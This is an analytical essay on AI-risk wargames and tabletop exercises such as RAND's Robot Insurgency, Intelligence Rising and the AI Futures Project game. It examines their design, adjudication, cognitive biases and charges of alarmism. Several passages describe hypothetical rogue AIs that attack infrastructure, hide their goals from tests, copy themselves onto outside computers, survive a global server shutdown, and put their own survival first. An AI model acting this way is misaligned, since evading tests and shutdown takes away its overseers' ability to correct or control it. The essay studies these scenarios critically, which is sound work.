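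According to the player, China had little to bargain with. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad, so when it proposed a pause, China was glad to take almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China couldn't get trading partners such as Brazil to back a counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose Washington. In the other game, where China wanted the pause, it had nothing to offer a leading country that didn't fear losing control. That game also began only about nine months before superintelligence arrived, which left China little time.

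This is one person's report of two games, each played once. The player kept the other participants' names private, so outsiders can't easily check the account. Someone else involved thought China could have played more boldly and wanted to try again. The AI's goals come from a new draw each time, and the player doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the game. China's choices, the draw and the AIs' persuasiveness could each have affected who won.

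Even so, the comparison shows how much a host decides by choosing a brief. Players who saw only the game with the cautious Americans would leave believing that a pause works if Washington wants one, while those who saw only the other game might conclude that Chinese caution counts for little. Hosts can address this by running both versions with the same players, or by having players swap countries halfway through.

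The briefs also assume a certain number of AIs. A critic of the second game expected a future with thousands or millions of AIs that have different goals, and wanted a more decentralised version. One of the people involved replied that the five largest groups of AIs in the game controlled about 90 percent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people, so it was reasonable to think in terms of one to four main factions. The same person also encouraged the critic to write a different version, which is a better answer than defending the assumption.

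Some events were not in any brief. Missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan, the largest source of new AI chips, more important. Each month of its production was now a bigger share of the chips that remained. The player thought something like this could happen in reality, for example if a new kind of AI needed different chips. Schelling thought games were good for producing this sort of idea.

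### Injects and options

In turn 1 of the Robot Insurgency, players disagreed over what to do because they didn't know who was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They felt they couldn't do all of this at the same time, so one of the main things they wanted from the government was a better ability to identify who was responsible.

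The players then learned from an inject, a single briefing set a week later in the story, that a rogue AI was responsible. Smith and colleagues trace four of the seven capabilities on their list to this second turn: a way to counterattack a rogue AI, secure communications, backups for critical infrastructure, and a private channel to Beijing about rogue AI. If the inject had named a Chinese military unit instead, the list would have been different, and the players' reasoning in turn 1 shows roughly how.

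The exercise's most robust findings depend much less on the inject and not at all on whom the designers decided to blame. Players looked for measures worth taking whoever was responsible, and named protecting critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

An inject can also defeat a policy. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions about criminals who use a fictional government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Turn 2 introduces a rival model that is just as capable, has few safety constraints and is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. This makes any leverage the players had over the first developer useless. Real governments could well face this problem. But the script guaranteed that any work players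 did in the first turn on regulating one company would be futile.

Organisers can fix this by writing more than one version of the second turn and choosing between them at random. In the Robot Insurgency, turn 1 could stay as it is, and the cause given in turn 2 could be AI agents, a foreign government or a faulty software update. Organisers could then compare what groups wanted after each version. This takes a few extra pages, but with four sessions only one or two groups would play each version.

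The list of options needs similar care. RAND's players discussed courses of action that their fictional staffs had prepared, and in the turn 1 summary the government considers whether to shut down digital systems "to contain AI agents". If players saw the option in those words, they got a hint about the culprit a turn early. Lists also favour action. Wargamers writing in War on the Rocks warn that games in general give players a strong bias towards action, unlike real life. An organiser can have players write down their own response before they see any list. The list should include waiting, with as good a case for it as for the other options.

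### Adjudication and Millennium Challenge 2002

RAND's script leaves little to adjudicate, but in a game where moves have consequences, whoever decides those consequences can undo what the players did. The standard example is Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million American military exercise with more than 13,500 personnel. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, its purpose was to assess "rapid decisive operations", a new way of fighting. In the game, set in 2007, a Blue team played the American forces and a smaller Red team, commanded by the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, played a hostile power in the Gulf. General Buck Kernan, who ran Joint Forces Command, had promised "free play" and said that Red could win.

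Blue sent Red an ultimatum that included a demand for surrender. Zenko (2015) describes in *Millennium Challenge* how Van Riper decided to strike first. He launched missiles from the ground, commercial ships and low-flying planes, and sent in speedboats packed with explosives. The attack sank 19 American ships, including an aircraft carrier, and Van Riper said it was over in ten minutes at most. Kernan then had the controllers refloat the ships, and the exercise went on.

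That August, Van Riper set out his complaints in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). He wrote that the controllers had counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship, because they worked backwards from the minimum number Blue needed to carry on. They changed the rules for night operations repeatedly, and one version let Blue, but not Red, start fights. They refused his requests to use chemical weapons. From 29 July, they bypassed him and gave orders directly to his chief of staff. When Blue couldn't muster enough force to take four islands, they scripted a surrender on two of them. He concluded that most encounters in the later stages were "built backward" from a result the controllers wanted.

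Kernan replied to the criticism at a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said that Van Riper had treated an experiment as if it were an exercise. The command had real troops and aircraft waiting, and the transport planes were available for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated the landing area, real commanders would have waited or gone elsewhere, but Kernan couldn't do either. He also thought the sinking was partly an accident of the simulation. The live ships had to use training lanes close to shore, and the computer moved the simulated fleet to match, so it was in plain view instead of beyond the horizon. His staff had also switched off the simulated ships' self-defence systems, which had been firing at commercial traffic. He denied that anyone had decided the result in advance, though he wished he hadn't used the words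 "free play".

Kernan's explanation weakens the sinking as evidence, but it also weakens the Blue victory, which came from the same simulation after his controllers had intervened. He can reasonably defend the interventions as a way to avoid wasting 13,500 people's time. They became misleading only if someone then cited the outcome as evidence that the new way of fighting worked. Kernan was fairly careful about this, telling reporters that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. But Zenko reports that senior officials claimed in press conferences that the exercise had validated every major concept.

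The command's own final report, made public years later, conceded much of Van Riper's case, stating that Red's freedom was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". Zenko doesn't think Van Riper was neutral either. He was a well-known sceptic of the new ideas and set out to win to expose their weaknesses. Zenko still considers the exercise useful. General B. B. Bell, who commanded Blue, said he had learned a great lesson from the loss, and he went on to set up at least 20 teams to play the adversary in later commands.

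Umpires can distort a result even without a policy agenda. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) describes how Japanese officers rehearsed the Battle of Midway in a wargame and lost several carriers. The umpires cancelled the losses to avoid offending the officers who had planned the operation, and Japan then lost carriers in the real battle.

Organisers can publish the rules in advance and say when they will overrule a result, and why. They can also log each intervention. Van Riper did this for Millennium Challenge, rating how badly each one damaged the assessment, from minor to very significant. A facilitator in an AI game could write, "Players shut down the data centres in time, but I ruled that one copy had escaped because we had an hour left." Readers could then see what the players achieved and what the facilitator changed.

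### Debrief questions and notes

When RAND's players revisited their first answers, they already knew that AI agents were responsible, so answers that blamed someone else looked foolish. Some groups also asked what could have prevented the crisis, but nobody had a comparable reason to ask which of their drastic early measures would have done harm if the cause had been ordinary. An organiser can ask both questions, and can have players write down their views before turn 1 so they don't have to reconstruct those views later.

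RAND wanted to learn from the sessions which issues players were struggling with, what capabilities they wished they had, and what plans somebody should write. These questions seem unlikely to produce the answer that nothing is needed. Players could have said that existing agencies and plans were enough, but they had just watched a disaster that the country wasn't ready for, and the questions didn't cover what they would give up to pay for the things they wanted. The sessions produced a list of seven capabilities and five plans.

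Smith and colleagues could fairly reply that they were looking for gaps, and that deciding which ones to fill is someone else's job. They say only that the items may be worth developing, now or later. Such a list can show someone who has already decided to prepare for a rogue AI where to start, but it can't help them decide whether to prepare for that rather than for a pandemic or an ordinary cyberattack, because any frightening scenario would produce a list too. Organisers who want an exercise to inform that choice can give players a fixed budget, or ask which existing plan they would have used first. RAND's planned reruns would also help, because if a group does no better with a new capability, that is evidence against buying it.

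Players disagreed about how to respond to the crisis. In two sessions they discussed what the public should do. Some favoured a kind of civil defence in which people might destroy machines that could be dangerous, while others replied that vigilantes could wreck systems the country needed to end the crisis. They agreed only that the government would need good public messaging. Players also raised security and civil rights concerns about building shutdown switches into networked products, and they weren't sure such switches would work on a machine the AI had already compromised. Their ideas for fighting back ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Smith and colleagues report no argument about whether the story was plausible, but players weren't asked to judge that, so the lack of argument doesn't show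 that they found it plausible.

Readers depend on the notes to learn about a session, and RAND's report combines the players' requests with the analysts' inferences from them. Players asked, for example, whether the government could shut down only the riskiest machines. The analysts inferred a need to know which machines were in use across the country, and perhaps to have shutdown switches and manual backups in them. That inference may well be right, but another analyst could have taken the same question as a reason to be wary of shutdowns altogether.

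Reports could mark such inferences and give numbers instead of "many participants" or "some". Organisers could also add a second notetaker who doubts the premise, and let players check the summary before publication. Any player who still disagrees should be able to add a dissent to the published report. Van Riper in effect wrote one, but the Pentagon took 22 years to release it, and then only in part. According to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024), a single request to declassify it took the last eleven of those years.

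## What players take away, and whether vividness misleads them

Organisers count on players remembering the crisis, and say that living through an emergency, even an invented one, teaches people things that no briefing can. The experience probably does affect people more strongly than a briefing would. But psychologists have known since the 1970s that picturing an event can make it seem more likely, even to people who have learned nothing new about it.

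### The case for learning by playing

Perla and McGrady (2011), two analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses, an American military research organisation, make one of the fullest cases for play in *Why Wargaming Works*. They call gaming a "story-living experience". Players make the decisions and deal with the results, whereas readers of a novel watch other people decide. Perla and McGrady think the brain treats this more like real life than like a book or a film, so a game can give people a "synthetic experience" of a crisis they have never had. They don't expect the real crisis to match the game, but they think a leader who has chosen between bad options under stress will cope better with the next such choice, whatever it concerns, and will at least know what to ask beforehand.

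They draw on the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who thought that people gain wisdom through experience. He argued that a teacher can supply that experience by putting people into one situation after another and discussing their mistakes. An official who plays a single two-hour scenario about a rogue AI has been through only the first of those situations. Following Dörner's whole method would largely answer Levine's complaint about playing only one scenario.

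In Perla and McGrady's best-known example, President Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's thriller about biological terrorism, in the late 1990s, and it affected him more than anything he had learned on the subject from official sources. He asked intelligence experts how credible the book was. In March 1998 the White House ran a wargame on biological terrorism, in April he called a special cabinet meeting, and he then asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. Perla and McGrady use this example to show the power of narrative. It should also worry anyone who runs exercises, since a thriller isn't evidence about terrorists. Clinton was right to ask the experts, but few players have access to intelligence experts.

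Perla and McGrady admit that wargaming has an uneven record. They credit the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s with helping to train the commanders who won the war in the Pacific. But a game FEMA played in July 2004 didn't seem to help the agency when Hurricane Katrina struck the following year. They also think games are both powerful and dangerous because players become more open to absorbing what happens to them, "for good or ill".

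Perla and McGrady's explanation of how this works supports the critics as much as the defenders. They describe research suggesting that readers at first believe everything in a story and only afterwards sort out what is fictional, and that they work harder at the sorting when they have to act on the information. In one experiment, students read either a plain account of how George Washington became the first US president or a version that made the outcome seem uncertain. Those who read the suspenseful version took longer to confirm that he had been the first president, though they already knew it. Perla and McGrady say the experiment "doesn't prove much", which is fair. But if they are right about the sorting, officials who don't have to make a decision about rogue AI soon have little reason to separate fact from fiction.

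### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Some of the most detailed evidence about players of an AI game comes from Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*. Three facilitators of Intelligence Rising reviewed the 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. They found that players' beliefs could change a lot, which hadn't been obvious to them at the start. Players got used to the idea that AI could transform society and could discuss it openly, though it might have sounded too speculative at work. Many became humbler about planning after other teams thwarted their strategies. Players also tended to arrive fairly confident about how AI would progress and leave with more respect for the uncertainty, whereas critics would expect them to leave surer of disaster.

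As the game went on, players worried less about data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms and more about catastrophe. The facilitators think this shows a broader perspective. That may be true, but players may only have been responding to the scenario, in which AI grows more powerful as play continues.

This evidence is weaker than the number of games suggests, because all of it comes from the facilitators. They describe their claims about players' beliefs as impressions formed while talking to players during and just after games. They had filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. Each facilitator separately listed lessons from memory, with the help of those records, and a fourth author who hadn't run any of the games led them in sorting the lessons into groups. The study doesn't include players' own answers. After spending an afternoon with a game's inventor, players are also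 unlikely to tell him that they learned nothing.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They point out that the three facilitators also designed the game and so push its stories in particular directions, and that the facilitators' reflections aren't independent because they compared notes over the years. The three are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. Their players were mostly young, educated and well off, and came from Europe and North America. In at least 25 of the games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. All five conference games took place at effective altruism gatherings, and many people in that movement work on AI risk.

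The study can therefore show what tends to happen when people who mostly know and care about AI risk play a game written by others who do, but not how the game would affect a sceptical official. The authors would like other teams to build their own games so that everyone can compare lessons. That would help more than running another 43 sessions of this game.

The designers had also written some of the lessons into the rules. They built the game so that companies race ahead and cause trouble unless governments act early, and then noticed that companies outpaced governments in most games. They report that humanity's survival nearly always came down to a roll of the dice, and call this "something that we should all find unacceptable", but they had chosen to include that roll in the game. Other observations depend more on the players. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the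 team about to release the most advanced AI the chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever took it, though many of these players knew about the dangers. That is useful evidence of how a race can affect people, at least in a game that a team can win.

The pace of the game is a harder case. The designers made AI improve faster than their own median estimates, partly to keep world politics familiar by shortening the time before advanced AI arrived. They say they never meant to convince anyone that this pace was accurate, but they did want players to conclude that progress might be faster than they had expected. To their chagrin, the sped-up version was surprisingly close to what happened over the next few years. Players who came to expect faster progress ended up nearer the truth, but only because the designers' exaggeration happened to be in the right direction. If AI had stalled,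 the same experience would have misled them.

The facilitators had the most exposure to these games, each running between 15 and 20. They write that this has significantly increased their concern about an AI race, and especially about a war over it. They have also become more accepting of China winning such a race, provided that Western states keep their autonomy. One apparent reason is that players acting as the Chinese government tended to take safety seriously. But most players were Europeans and Americans, who, the facilitators observe, felt less comfortable playing Chinese roles. The games therefore mainly show how Westerners imagine China and provide almost no evidence about China itself. Real events in those years may also have changed the facilitators' minds, and their study cannot separate the two influences.

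Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition leading to reckless use of unsafe technology. The games can't validate that alarm, since the designers started with it and wrote it into the rules. Levine warned in 1964 that people would read games this way.

### Two players' accounts

Adler published an account of an AI Futures Project game in June 2025, and wrote in its title that the game had changed how he thinks about AI risk. About a dozen people played for an afternoon, and a member of the project's team facilitated. Adler played an AI whose character, determined by dice, wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. He says this gave him an interesting perspective on what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers wanted.

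This is good testimony that a knowledgeable player found the afternoon worthwhile. It doesn't show how much the game moved him or whether a well-written briefing would have done the same. Adler also counts himself among the researchers who believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. A post in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, from thirteen days earlier warns that an AI with a survival instinct would be dangerous. The game gave him a way to act out a fear he already had. He does not assume that rapid AI development will happen, though, and says the point of playing is to understand it "if it does happen".

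Another player, writing in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, describes a game in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, with well-known AI thinkers and current or former officials. When the AI rebelled openly, the players had every server in the world unplugged, which took a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players had lost. At the end they largely agreed that it would probably have outmanoeuvred everyone else.

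Players could take two lessons from the exercise. The first is that a shutdown that takes months may come too late. People who weren't there can check this argument, for example by asking an engineer how long a shutdown would take. The second is the players' shared view of what the AI would have done next, which is harder to use because it is a guess by people who had just lost to it.

### What imagining an event does to its odds

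The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman argued in *Judgment Under Uncertainty* that people use a few mental shortcuts to estimate the likelihood of uncertain events. One is to judge by how easily examples come to mind. Someone judging whether a politician will lose an election, for instance, might think of ways he could lose support. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes a series of experiments with 877 people in which this shortcut generally worked, because common things do tend to come to mind more easily. It also led to systematic mistakes, because other things affect how easily examples come to mind.

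People often judge how common something is by how easily they can remember examples. This usually works because people remember more examples of common events, such as shop closures, than of rarer ones, such as bank robberies. It works less well after an exercise, because the designer decides what players will remember.

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event is enough to make it seem more likely. Earlier researchers had found that people who explained a hypothetical event came to think it more probable, and had attributed this to the causal connections people made while explaining. Carroll suspected that ease of imagining might produce the same effect. Before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked some of a group of 97 undergraduates to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning.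 Those who imagined a Carter victory gave Carter better odds. In a second experiment, students imagined either a good or a bad season for the University of Pittsburgh's football team, and those who imagined a good one were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major end-of-season game. According to *The Availability Heuristic*, an open textbook chapter, Carroll concluded that imagining an event could by itself lead people to judge it more likely.

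Neither group in the election experiment learned anything about Carter or Ford, so the gap between their predictions was entirely distortion. Carter won, which put the students told to picture him winning closer to the truth, but only because of that instruction. Similarly, a player can leave an AI game with a more accurate belief without having learned anything.

Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and two colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Some read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others read about symptoms that were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the easy symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, while trying to imagine the hard ones made them think it was less likely.

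This second result supports the defenders of AI exercises. Most officials find a rogue AI harder to picture than a flood or a bomb, so they may be underrating it for the same bad reason that students underrated the strange disease. An exercise makes it easier to picture. The result also implies that a muddled exercise, in which players struggle to see how an AI could take over anything, might leave them less worried than before.

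Larry Gregory, Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982) found a similar effect when they visited householders in Arizona. They told some about the advantages of cable television, then a novelty, and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying it. About 47 percent of the second group later subscribed, compared with about 20 percent of the first. This study is more relevant to advocacy than the student experiments, because the householders were adults who spent their own money some time after the visit. But cable television was harmless and already on sale. Nobody knows how large the effect would be on experienced officials after two hours of a loss-of-control scenario, and people with firm views may move less than people with none.

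### Plausible steps and unlikely stories

A long scenario can also mislead through the conjunction error, the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. They can't be, because whenever both happen, each one happens. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The typical estimates were 0.14 percent for the first and 0.47 percent for the second. Adding the invasion should have lowered the estimate, but it gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe.

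An AI crisis scenario is a chain of such reasons. In the example below, each step has a 70 percent chance of happening if all the earlier steps have happened. The figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Chance of this step, given the earlier ones | Chance that the story gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds an AI that can do its own researchers' jobs | 70% | 70% |
| The AI has goals its makers didn't intend | 70% | 49% |
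| The company's tests miss this | 70% | 34% |
| The AI copies itself onto outside computers | 70% | 24% |
| Governments fail to contain it | 70% | 17% |

Each step is more likely than not, but the story as a whole is about five times more likely to fail at some step than to happen. The game obscures this because each step simply happens, so by the last turn players rightly treat the first four as certain. A player may correctly remember that each turn followed naturally from the one before, and still be badly mistaken if she concludes that the ending was probable.

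Defenders have good replies to this. The 17 percent is the chance of only one of many stories in which people lose control of an AI. For example, the AI might escape without having fooled any tests, because its makers released it anyway. The total risk from all such stories could be much higher, and even 17 percent would be an alarming chance of catastrophe.

The arithmetic can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose a critic considers the fourth step by itself and puts the chance that an AI will copy itself onto outside computers at 20 percent. With that figure in the table, the chance of the whole story falls to about 5 percent. But the fourth step comes after the AI has hidden its goals from its makers, and an AI that can do that is more likely to be able to escape. The critic has to estimate each step as though the earlier ones had happened, as players do. A critic can also make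 almost any event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps.

### When a changed belief is a lesson

Suppose an official realises during an exercise that she doesn't know who has the legal authority to close a data centre. She has learned something she can check the next morning. Now suppose her estimate of the chance of a loss of control within five years also rises from 2 percent to 20 percent. Some of that rise may be learning if the facilitator or another player gave her an argument she hadn't heard, such as a reason why tests might miss an AI's real goals. If she only spent two hours watching a loss of control happen in the exercise, she is in the same position as Carroll's students.

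The hardest case is someone who had never thought about the question. She said 2 percent without really estimating, because the danger sounded like a film, and two hours of play might make her notice that she had no good reason for the number. Defenders can go further and say that vividness already shapes everyone's priorities. On this view, people can easily picture wars and terrorist attacks because they have happened, but they overlook dangers without a precedent, and an exercise only corrects that imbalance.

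This is a good argument for paying attention to the danger, but it doesn't establish how likely the danger is. An official who has neglected a risk should look into it, and she may conclude that its probability is 20 percent or half a percent, but the exercise doesn't help her decide which. She has probably neglected solar storms and crop diseases as well, and if she plays only the AI scenario, she will start paying attention to AI and put it ahead of those risks. Clinton's approach is sensible here. The shock of the story is a reason to ask someone knowledgeable whether it could happen, and the answer should then count for more than the shock.

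### What it would take to measure the effect

Nobody appears to have published a controlled before-and-after comparison for a game about loss of control. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that they were using surveys and interviews to study Intelligence Rising's effect on players more rigorously, but as of October 2026 the results don't seem to have come out. RAi UK, a British programme on responsible AI, has adapted a megagame, a game for many players in teams, so that researchers can collect data from it. The programme has run it with students, researchers and practitioners in Britain and Australia, but the scenarios concern misinformation, fairness and when to trust AI recommendations. The designers of a board game that teaches basic knowledge of AI have tested players before and after play. Before-and-after testing is therefore practical, though effects on knowledge are easier to test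 than effects on judgement.

A useful study would survey players before they read any background material, right after the debrief, and again a few months later, when the excitement has worn off. The questions should separate how likely players think a loss of control is from how ready they think the government is and which policies they support. They should also ask about a danger the exercise didn't cover, such as a pandemic. If players come out more worried about that too, the session has made them gloomier in general. Someone other than the facilitator should collect the answers, anonymously.

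Surveys alone can't show what caused a change, so the researchers would also need to assign people at random to control groups. One group would get a briefing with the same facts and arguments but no role-play, to test the claim that play teaches what a briefing can't. Another would play a version in which the AI turns out to be easy to contain, to test whether the odds players give depend on the ending they saw, much as the estimates of Carroll's students depended on the result they pictured.

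Players in the same room influence one another, so the number of sessions in a study would matter more than the number of people. A single event with a dozen guests would show almost nothing. The 38 Intelligence Rising games held outside conferences, usually with eight to twelve players each, would have involved roughly 300 to 450 people, enough for a modest first study. RAND could run a stronger one with the hundreds of sessions in its series.

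Researchers could also check players' beliefs against events. Before they leave, players and the briefing-only group could each forecast a few things that will be known within a year, such as whether a company will report that one of its AI models has escaped a test environment. If the players' forecasts are more accurate, that would suggest the exercise taught them something about the world. If the players are more worried but no more accurate, that would support the critics' claim that vividness misleads.

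## What alarmism means, and whether the charge fits

Alarmism means warning of a danger more strongly than the evidence and the stakes justify. Whether an exercise was alarmist therefore depends on the danger as well as on what the organisers did. Fear alone doesn't show that it was, since a player may leave more worried than she arrived either because the organisers exaggerated or because she had underrated a real danger.

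Dictionaries differ on whether an alarmist has to be wrong. Merriam-Webster defines *alarmism* as "the often unwarranted exciting of fears or warning of danger", so a warranted warning can still count. Dictionary.com counts only alarm raised without sufficient reason. The narrower sense suits this debate, because critics wouldn't object to a warning they thought was justified.

### Exaggerations, false alarms and frightening truths

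In *Democratic Alarmism*, Pearson (2026) lists several ways political leaders exaggerate threats. They may overstate how bad a threat is, for example by saying a virus kills 5 percent of the people who catch it when they believe the figure is nearer 1 percent. They may claim that it is closer or more likely than they believe. They may also describe only the worst case and leave out milder ones, which can mislead people without any false statement. Exercises are most prone to this last kind of exaggeration, because a two-hour session has time for only one scenario and organisers seldom choose a mild one.

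Pearson measures exaggeration against what the speaker believes, so on this account alarmism always involves deception. An organiser who sincerely overrates the danger tenfold would not count as alarmist, nor would she count as manipulative on Noggle's account. Comparing her warning with the available evidence would reveal her mistake. Pearson also distinguishes benign alarmism, in which a leader exaggerates a risk to protect the public, from malign alarmism, in which the leader does so to gain power. This difference matters mainly for deciding how much blame the leader deserves.

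A false alarm is a warning of something that then doesn't happen, and it needn't be alarmist. If a forecaster gives a hurricane a 30 percent chance of hitting a city and it turns out to sea, her forecast may still have been right. A worst-case plan includes no estimate of likelihood. A hospital that plans for a week without electricity isn't predicting one, and the plan becomes alarmist only if somebody cites it as evidence that the power will fail.

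A warning can also be frightening because it is true. Pearson describes the political theorist Robert Goodin's argument that people can recite the statistics about a health risk but not grasp how serious it is until they feel some fear. If Goodin is right, frightening officials about a real danger could improve their judgement. Pearson is more doubtful that fear helps when the threat is to a whole society, because such threats can leave people feeling they have only one reasonable option. An AI takeover would be a threat of that kind, so organisers who want fear to help players understand it should leave them several reasonable responses.

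Waiting to see what happens won't always settle whether a warning was alarmist. The sociologist Anthony Giddens, whom Pearson also discusses, observed that a successful warning looks like scaremongering afterwards because the danger never arrives. After public campaigns helped to contain AIDS in rich countries, people accused their governments of exaggerating it. But anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning prevented the danger. The claim was credible for AIDS because the epidemic kept spreading elsewhere, which showed how serious the threat had been.

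### When preparing pays

The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He was answering a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that had dismissed talk of existential risk from AI, meaning a danger to humanity's survival, as fearmongering. Neither he nor *Nature* was discussing exercises, but his principle applies to them, and a simple formula makes it more exact. Preparing for a danger pays when

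p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability of the event, r is the share of the loss that preparing would avert, L is the loss, and C is the cost of preparing.

Suppose a loss of control would cause $10 trillion in damage, and a government is considering two measures: an emergency plan and a sweeping rule on AI development. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the loss averted | Pays if the probability is above |
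|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan | $50 million | 1% | 0.05% |
| Sweeping rule | $100 billion | 10% | 10% |

If the event happens, the plan saves 1 percent of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. It costs $50 million, so it is worth buying if the event has more than a 1 in 2,000 chance. The rule would save $1 trillion and cost $100 billion, so it is worth adopting only if the chance is more than 1 in 10. An official who puts the chance at 1 percent should want the plan, because its expected saving of $1 billion is 20 times its cost, but reject the rule, because its expected saving is a tenth of its cost.

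A scenario can therefore justify a plan without justifying a law. An exercise may help officials estimate r, because players can try out a plan and notice where it fails, but it can't help them estimate p. An organiser who shows players a gruesome takeover, tells them it is unlikely and asks for an emergency plan isn't being alarmist. If she uses the same session to ask for the rule, she needs a separate argument that the chance is above 10 percent.

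The formula is limited because nobody can measure p for an event without precedent. Price replies that risk managers often have to work with rough and disputed expert judgements, and that doing nothing is also a choice. But those judgements can differ widely. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 when the physicist Richard Feynman asked them after the *Challenger* exploded in 1986. With estimates that far apart, officials couldn't agree even on the $50 million plan.

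The size of L raises a different problem, because nobody agrees on how large a loss human extinction would be. If L is large enough, the formula justifies almost any expense, however small p is. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but this reply works only if those probabilities are well founded.

The formula also leaves out the harm that preparing might do, which should be counted in C. For example, a nervous official might use an emergency shutdown power during an ordinary outage. The formula doesn't compare the AI plan with others that may do more good for the same money, either. But a plan for isolating infected data centres would also help against ordinary cyberattacks, so it is better value than the table suggests.

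### Whether the event is too unlikely

The charge of fearmongering combines four claims: that the event is too unlikely to warrant the warning, that fear produces bad policy, that it distracts people from the harm AI already does, and that repeated warnings lose their effect. Only the first bears on whether a warning is alarmist, since an accurate warning could also lead to bad policy or lose its effect through repetition. The critics below were writing about AI catastrophe in general or about a written scenario, not about an exercise.

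James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* that the idea of an existential threat from AI is nonsense. His main evidence is a list of past panics that came to nothing, including predictions of famine and overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think AI is likely to kill everyone, reply to this kind of argument in *Aren’t people always panicking and overreacting to things?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that some panics are groundless, but point out that chlorofluorocarbons were destroying the ozone layer until governments banned them by treaty.

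Lewis's list is a fair reason to start out sceptical, but it can't show that a danger is too unlikely to plan for. A hundred failed warnings would still be compatible with a 1 percent chance that the next one is right, which is 20 times the threshold for the emergency plan. One of his examples also counts against him. He mentions a pundit who warned in 2019 of a coming pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions of people, and points out that Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years. The pundit's number was too high, but anyone who had acted on the warning would have been glad they did.

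The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, makes a more careful case against the story behind the AI Futures Project's game. He calls it a work of fiction dressed up to look like science, and complains that it offers no serious analysis of alternatives. He supposes that the story needs eight things to happen and gives each a 5 percent chance, which he considers generous. If the eight are independent, the chance that all of them happen is about 4 in 100 billion. At those odds, the emergency plan would be worth about four dollars if this story were the only way to lose the $10 trillion.

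This result depends heavily on the 5 percent figure. At 50 percent each, the chance of all eight steps happening is about 1 in 256, and the plan would be worth roughly $390 million. Marcus says he assumes independence for simplicity, but the assumption matters because an AI good enough to speed up AI research would make several of the later steps more likely. His objection that the story skips over how each new AI gets built is better than his arithmetic, since players can ask the facilitator about it.

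Max Harms defends the AI 2027 story in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI. He says that, as far as he knows, nobody involved expects events to move as fast as they do in the story. The story follows the most likely next step at each point, which leaves out the wars, scandals and shortages that would probably slow things down. In April 2025, forecasts for human-level AI on two prediction sites had a most likely date of around 2027 but a median of 2031. Harms still thinks there is a strong chance that AI will effectively wipe out humanity within about six years.

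Under Pearson's definition, it is alarmism to present a danger as closer than you believe it is. The AI Futures Project did disclose the difference between the timing it presented and the timing it believed, but Harms says the disclosure was in places such as a footnote and wishes it had been more visible. Someone who has only played the game, which begins in January 2028 in the Montréal version, may never see the footnote. One sentence about the difference in the opening briefing would solve this.

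In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology (formerly AI Snake Oil), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the probability estimates themselves. They call the figures "pseudo-quantification", meaning that a percentage makes speculation look like measurement. They write that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasion, but they accept that by the time anyone has concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late. A reader, Aryeh Englander, replied in a comment that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary either.

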